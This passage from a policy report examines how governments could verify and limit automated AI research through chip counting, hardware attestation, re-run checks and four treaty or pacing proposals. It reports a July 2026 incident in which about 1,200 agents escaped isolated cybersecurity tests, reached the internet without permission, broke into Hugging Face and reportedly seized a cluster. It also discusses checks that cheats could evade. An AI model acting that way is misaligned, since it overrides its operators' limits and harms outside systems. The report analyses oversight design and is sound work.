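### Chips that report, and work done twice

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most precise information. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts code and data so that outsiders, including the data center's operator, can't read them. It can also sign a statement of which software it is running. An inspector could compare that statement with the developer's declaration without seeing the model or the data.

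Cloud companies already use some of these features to protect customers. Using them between rival states is harder, because each side must trust a chip that the other side may have designed, made or opened up. Baker and colleagues expect that insecure chips may need replacing, and that even with trustworthy basic software, inspectors would need new methods to detect deliberately disguised code. Encryption can also make taps less useful, because as chip makers encrypt more of the traffic between chips, taps will record messages that nobody can check without the keys.

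Inspectors can also repeat part of the declared work. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, load the copy from the start of each into a cluster that both sides trust, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that the result matches the copy from the end. If 1% of the intervals are falsely reported, checking 300 random intervals gives a 95% chance of including at least one false report.

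That calculation assumes that the re-run exposes every false interval it hits. But two honest runs of the same job can differ slightly because chips round numbers and add them up in different orders. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat may stay within that tolerance. Detecting code and data designed to fool such checks is another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Re-running also covers only declared jobs, so inspectors have to combine it with metering to show that the declarations are complete.

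A successful re-run shows that a job was what the developer claimed. Someone still has to decide whether the job was forbidden research, and few companies would let a rival's experts read their code. An AI inspector could make that decision instead. Both sides would vet the model, seal it in the trusted cluster with the developer's records, and allow it to send out only a short verdict. Plan A uses a similar arrangement to supervise AI workers, in which AI systems from other companies and countries watch the workers and report anything suspicious to people.

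Such an inspector would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs a day, and 100 of them are forbidden research. An inspector that catches 99% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 1,098 jobs a day, of which only 99 are forbidden. If a person needs two hours to check each flagged job, checking this one company's jobs will take about 275 full-time reviewers. This use of AI is still only a design, and no error rate has been published for it.

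*What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that people will still have to interpret the evidence, for example by deciding whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. It proposes rules of conduct for the people who decide. Lower error rates would help more than such rules, because even a well-meaning official who faces eleven alarms for every real violation will dismiss most of them.

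### Why research is hard to recognise

A flagship training run is relatively easy to recognise, because tens of thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. Both of the agent's tests in the earlier example are below that scale.

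A leading developer's research as a whole easily exceeds that scale, so inspectors could watch the buildings where it happens. Inside, however, they would see thousands of short jobs. A bank training a model to detect fraud or a laboratory studying proteins runs jobs of the same size with much the same arithmetic, and the developer's jobs differ from theirs in what people intend to learn from the results.

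Smaller jobs also leave fewer traces. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips by copper, so the 64-chip test would fit inside one rack, and taps between racks would record none of its training traffic. Taps on the storage network could still record the data the test read and the model it saved.

AI systems doing AI research are even harder to distinguish from those serving customers. A model that plans an experiment and a model that helps a customer write software perform the same kinds of operations on the same chips, and only the text differs. Some customers are AI developers, so serving them can also be AI research. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder still, because the model being trained spends much of its time writing attempted answers, as it would for customers.

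Kokotajlo wants research sites to be open to outsiders and customer-serving sites to remain private. Inspectors would have to confirm that the private sites serve customers without reading the conversations. Outgoing traffic would give them a rough indication, since a unit that serves customers sends out hundreds of thousands of tokens a second, while one that trains a model can use full power and send out almost nothing. But the traffic also looks normal when the developer is its own customer.

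Watching experiments may be more practical than watching the AI systems that do research. An AI system that proposes a new training method usually has to train a model to test it, and training leaves more evidence than conversation does. Whether limiting experiments alone would be enough depends on how easily AI labour can replace them.

People who work at a developer know what its computing jobs are for. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work among their six layers of verification, and consider whistleblower programmes close to ready. How well these methods work depends on how many people must take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Automation makes them less reliable because a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers.

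### Limits that need only a count

Some limits work even if inspectors never learn what the chips are doing.

| Limit | What officials have to know | Do they have to tell workloads apart? |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips made per year | Factory output | No |
| Chips a country or developer may have | Number of chips, and who owns or rents them | No |
| Chips at one site | Number, location and connections | No |
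| Operations in one training run | Which jobs belong to the same run | Yes |
| Share of chips used for research | Which chips are serving customers | Yes |
| Pause in automated research while other services continue | The purpose of each job and each AI agent | Yes, in the most detail |

The limits that officials are closest to being able to enforce restrict research least directly. Under a cap on total chips, a developer can still move chips from customers to experiments. A limit on the share used for research prevents that, but enforcing it accurately depends on recognising which chips are doing research. Kokotajlo, for example, suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and no more than 20% for research and development. With 1.7 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI could then use 340,000 for research. If 5% of the chips supposedly serving customers were really doing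 research, OpenAI would be using another 68,000 for research and exceeding the limit by a fifth.

This would be easier if a developer had to do all its research in designated buildings. Officials could then limit research by counting the chips there. Elsewhere, they would need to detect any training, without having to judge its purpose. Cankaya recommends first demonstrating network taps at sites that only run finished models, which would test this arrangement. Small experiments inside one rack would remain the hardest to detect.

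### When the tools could be ready

Astral Codex Ten said in July 2026 that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, so it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The writer has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the work but also has reason to believe in it. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Even if both estimates are right, governments might have only months to install the equipment and learn to use it.

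Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around both the features inside chips and the devices attached to them until researchers make substantial progress, but their summary of the problem gives no date for that progress. They call for teams to try to defeat each design. Their working paper draws on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, so it is better evidence of what could work than of how well anything works.

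Money looks like a smaller obstacle than time. The 80,000 Hours summary estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center. Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and Cankaya says the field urgently needs more people with experience in networks, hardware and security.

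IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build test facilities, coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center and run prize competitions. IFP also asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, though that money would cover much more than verification. In the most useful competition, one team would mix forbidden experiments with ordinary training and serving customers, and another would try to find the experiments using only the instruments and records that a treaty would allow. This would give governments the first measured rates of missed violations and false alarms.

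## Policy designs that would limit research through compute

Four recent proposals would use control of chips to slow or steer automated AI research. The strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for MIRI. The others are the AI Futures Project's Plan A, IFP's plan for "pacing" research, and a set of options from Chan and colleagues.

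| Design | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | Treatment of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Size of training runs, size of unregistered clusters, some research | US and China, with inspectors in data centers | Ban on the research that produces them |
| Plan A, July 2026 | How capable AI systems may be, with a ceiling that rises over time | US and China, inspecting each other's data centers | Slowed by regulation, and published |
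| IFP, August 2026 | Chips and staff used for the riskiest research | US government, through incentives | No general limit |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Particular research jobs, or the growth of capabilities | Governments, with data center operators and developers | Covered if the limit is on capabilities |

### A treaty that restricts chips and research

The MIRI draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, for decades if necessary. It sets four numerical limits:

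| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owning connected AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must keep them in a declared, inspected building |
| Training a new model | 10²² operations | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Training an existing model further | 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would prohibit training models much smaller than today's flagships, since DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute allowed.

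Most research would still fit under these limits. The small overnight test from the earlier example uses a tenth of the operations set as the approval threshold. Sixteen unregistered chips could finish it in about two and a half days, or run about 150 such tests a year. The larger test, at 10²⁴ operations, is right at the threshold and would need approval. The draft counts a large search over training settings as a single run, but tests of unrelated ideas would presumably count separately.

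Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as hardware. One of them, Peter Barnett, found in the study described earlier that about half of the innovations he examined would have been allowed under a cap of eight H100s. The draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, on training models outside monitored buildings, and on designing and making better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only approved methods.

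The case for these restrictions is that a hardware limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the limit would have to drop that far in little more than a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

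The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the change would lapse unless both the US and China approved it, so either government could stop the limits from keeping up with better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues focused the draft on training because the models of the time did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption has become much less reliable since November 2025. Anthropic now reports that AI systems complete about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control how people run them. Checking this would be more invasive, and they thought it might become impossible. A government that adopted the draft today would probably need these added controls and the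 more invasive checks.

### Plan A: more chips, slower algorithms

Plan A also puts almost all chips in inspected buildings, but it lets the number of chips grow. In the scenario, the US and China agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than the AI Futures Project would otherwise expect.

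In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo said the plan's first two principles are buying time and making all AI research public. Publishing the research would help anyone running a hidden project, so most progress under the plan is meant to come from more chips.

Suppose the declared projects have 1.8 million chips and a hidden project has 18,000. If the declared projects publish algorithms that are 100 times more efficient, the hidden project can train models that used to take 1.8 million chips. If they instead get 100 times more chips, the hidden project gains nothing, and the declared projects' lead in chips grows from 100-fold to 10,000-fold.

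Publication is also supposed to make companies less eager to look for better algorithms, since their rivals could use anything they found. The AI Futures Project calls this "a feature, not a bug". On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, critics of the plan replied that a company could still profit from being first and that freedom to publish attracts good researchers. One participant reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, had largely accepted the point about attracting researchers. Dean said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

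Officials would then have to judge research ideas, and another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubts they could do it well. In an example the participant imagines, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a data set that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the data also made the model smarter. By the time an overworked US agency contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest the method may make models more deceptive, but by then a ban would require a dispute between heads of government. The participant thinks this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most.

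### The case for restricting chips instead

The same participant trusts governments much more to control physical objects such as chips, factories and lithography machines. A variant called Plan A* would keep many of Plan A's other measures but restrict the supply of chips. Algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly, because researchers would have less compute. The participant who proposed Plan A* in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks that it would gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many scenarios.

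That estimate came without a calculation, and it requires chip restrictions to greatly slow algorithmic progress. Suppose a dangerous system becomes possible on the available chips once algorithms are a thousand times more efficient. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, this takes three years. To make it take 15, the restrictions would have to reduce the yearly gain to about 1.6-fold, making research five times slower.

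If compute has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, and pace is proportional to research effort, this would require cutting research compute about 11-fold. The cut would have to be deeper if AI labour kept growing or if compute were easier to replace than their calculation assumes.

Plan A adds compute and tries to slow algorithmic progress, while Plan A* restricts compute and accepts some algorithmic progress. Which is better depends largely on how large experiments must be to be informative. If only large experiments are informative, restricting chips also slows algorithmic progress, and officials can enforce the restriction by counting chips. If small experiments are enough, researchers with few chips will keep making discoveries, and anyone who later gets more chips can apply all those discoveries at once.

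### What remains if the agreement collapses

Plan A treats moving too slowly as a risk because arms control agreements often end. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Plan A aims to finish the most important safety work before something similar happens.

If Plan A collapsed early, it would leave behind a huge stock of chips and many undiscovered algorithms. In the earlier feedback model with φ = 0.5, software becomes 100 times more efficient in 1.8 years. With 100 times as many chips, the same improvement would take about a week, or about two months if research effort grew only with the square root of the number of chips. Long training runs would slow the real process, but governments would still have little time to negotiate a new agreement.

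Plan A protects against this through what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured chip destruction". Each side's data centers would be located where the other side could destroy them. A participant in the discussion mentions a proposal to put data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese bombs. This arrangement would remove one side's chips only if the other side's government was willing to attack and did so before the first side had gained much from using them.

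Plan A* would leave fewer chips and more efficient algorithms. No government could suddenly use an enormous stock of compute, but each remaining chip would be more useful, so smaller groups could train dangerous models. Another proposal in the AI Futures Project discussion would reduce this risk by destroying many existing chips, along with the most advanced factories and lithography machines. Its proponent estimates that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. The delay may be shorter, because if algorithms became 100 times more efficient in the meantime, developers would need only a hundredth as many chips, and older factories might be able to make them.

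A hidden project would also matter more in a world with few chips. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have little influence under Plan A because everyone else would have far more. If governments had dismantled the industry, the same project could be the world's most advanced. It might improve algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 during the 2030s and come within a few years of automating AI research.

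The proponent of dismantling replies that most chips fail after about five years, and puts the chance that spies would find a secret project at over 70%. The proponent also argues that a secret AI system would have no large clusters or robot factories to take over. The AI Futures Project accepts that dismantling could be at least as good as Plan A, but its models of secret projects are inconclusive.

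### Moving chips out of risky research

IFP is more worried about slowing useful technology than either of these groups. It defines pacing as a conditional rule, under which experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making AI research safer, or strengthening defences against attacks that use AI.

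IFP doesn't set thresholds, and it leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on particular capabilities. In practice, it mostly recommends preparations, such as verification equipment and better reporting by companies. It also wants the US to restrict China's access to chips and to build more power plants and data centers, so total US compute would grow. Research under its form of pacing might still advance much faster than it does today.

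In the earlier example, OpenAI used 595,000 chips for experiments. Suppose it crossed a threshold and switched half of them to serving customers. It could then run only half as many experiments of the same size. But OpenAI would still have the chips and could quickly switch them back. Inspectors would have to check continually that the chips were serving customers, which is among the hardest things to verify.

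The extra service would also bring in revenue that OpenAI could spend on more chips, so pacing could fund faster research later. This is acceptable if the aim is to avoid sudden jumps in capability, but not if it is to stay below some dangerous level.

### Pausing particular jobs

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider several options, though the paper does not choose between them. One is closer oversight of data centers that do automated AI research, in which operators and developers would agree in advance on how to pause particular jobs. Others are to run some AI systems on networks with no outside connection, and to place independent inspectors inside companies. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which these measures would affect.

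An incident in July 2026 shows why operators may need a way to impose a pause themselves. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. IFP adds that they took over an OpenAI computing cluster. A pause that depends on software inside a cluster the agents control might not work, so the operator would need to be able to cut power or network connections in a way the agents could not block.

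Another option is to limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. This would address better algorithms more directly than a limit on chips, because it covers improvements from any source. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capabilities have been rising by 0.55 points a year, so a limit of 1.1 points a year would allow twice that pace.

A developer may not know that a model will exceed a capability limit until it has trained the model. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computing operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Under a capability limit, officials would need to test each model before the developer used it for research, and decide what to do with any that were too capable.

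### A dangerous algorithm on modest hardware

A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion argues that controlling large data centers might not be enough, because if researchers can share ideas freely, they will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Someone replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. But researchers can discover a scale-dependent improvement with little compute, as they did with the Transformer.

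Another reply is that a group that can train a model with little compute may still lack the chips to run many copies of it. At the earlier estimate of 12 AI researchers per H100, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered could run about 190. OpenAI could run one to two million on a tenth or less of its chips. The shortage of chips would limit a small group that wanted to automate a whole field of research, but one copy might be enough for a group that wanted to make a biological weapon.

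The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that controlling chips will eventually stop working. According to Astral Codex Ten, once researchers can train dangerous AI on university-grade hardware, rival governments will be unable to verify an agreement, since anyone could hide a few machines. Plan A therefore aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two, while Scher and colleagues try to prevent researchers from discovering how to train dangerous AI on such hardware. If both approaches fail, governments are left with defences such as the cybersecurity and biosecurity measures that IFP recommends.

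### Banning research or publishing it

Governments have restricted publication before. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Biologists accepted voluntary limits on some genetic engineering experiments in 1975, but they were trying to prevent accidents in a young field, whereas AI companies would be giving up very profitable research.

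Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. These methods become less useful as AI systems replace those experts.

Publishing everything lets outsiders check companies' claims about safety. The AI Futures Project fears that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But publication can't be undone, and critics point out that a newly published technique might greatly increase the danger from model weights that anyone can already download.

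A critic in the discussion suggests a compromise in which only researchers with security clearance may see advanced work, while US and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories. This would keep new algorithms from criminals and small groups, but not from the two governments. Another participant points out that both governments could then secretly run a very efficient algorithm, so an agreement between rival governments would still depend on finding hidden chips.

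### Power over competitors

An official who can pause research can also favour one developer. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except the one it prefers. Even a short pause could be decisive once research accelerates. At the tenfold pace they consider possible, a company paused for five weeks while its rivals continued would fall behind by about a year of progress at today's rate.

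The MIRI draft would also give officials power over much smaller developers. Before starting a run larger than 10²² operations, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and inspectors from either the US or China could refuse permission. A run of 10²² operations takes about 9,400 H100-hours at 30% efficiency, which costs about $21,000 at $2.25 an hour. A hospital in India might therefore need approval from Chinese inspectors to train a model, although the draft allows easier approval for medical uses.

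Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, shared control between countries, and openness as safeguards. But they argue that without an agreement, superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is good if superintelligence is close, but poor if it is decades away.

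IFP prefers to avoid creating an agency that officials are likely to misuse or rules that disadvantage cautious companies. A published threshold that applies to every developer would help with both. It would give officials less discretion than the power to pause jobs they judge dangerous, but would be easier to evade.

### Lost benefits and safety research

All four groups accept that slowing AI progress has drawbacks. More capable AI could speed up medical research and economic growth. It might also help with other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, so Astral Codex Ten argues that a delay can become too long even if AI is very dangerous. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models and permits larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but it gives up most of the benefits of more capable general-purpose models. IFP's plan gives up the fewest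 of these benefits because it moves chips to serving customers and other useful work.

Dismantling chip factories would cost the most. The most advanced factories also make processors for phones and computers, so destroying them would do great damage to the rest of the electronics industry. The policy's proponent in the AI Futures Project discussion, however, expects few large effects outside the AI industry. A production limit on AI chips alone, which the MIRI draft allows, would avoid most of the damage to other electronics.

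Safety researchers also need chips, because they train models to study how dangerous behaviour develops and increasingly use AI systems to do the research. In an Anthropic test that IFP describes, AI systems closed 97% of the performance gap on an AI safety problem, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The problem had a clear score, which suits AI systems, so the result may not extend to vaguer safety questions.

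Plan A depends on work like this because it uses very large numbers of AI researchers to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on them, because the first systems able to do the work may be untrustworthy or not good enough. One critic of Plan A argues that the most promising safety research is theoretical and will need hardly any compute for decades. If so, a chip shortage would slow dangerous research much more than safety research.

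Governments could also reserve chips for safety research. Chan and colleagues suggest allocating compute to it, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. But safety and capability research overlap. The AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without also improving algorithms. A developer could therefore describe much of its ordinary research as safety work, and inspectors would have to read its plans and results to check.

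### What governments have adopted

Political support for the stricter designs is weak. Plan A puts the chance of its happening at 3–15%, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese business website. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and proposed reaching it in stages, starting with measures that build trust. Industry leaders have become more open to the general idea. According to IFP, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have said they would support managing the pace of AI development.

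The US measures of November and December 2026 are closest to IFP's recommendations on export controls. The BIS rule on rented chips and the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to add to the defence legislation would make it harder for Chinese companies to get compute, but would not limit research by US developers. The Chip Security Act could still help with a later agreement, since inspectors could more easily count exported chips that already report their location.
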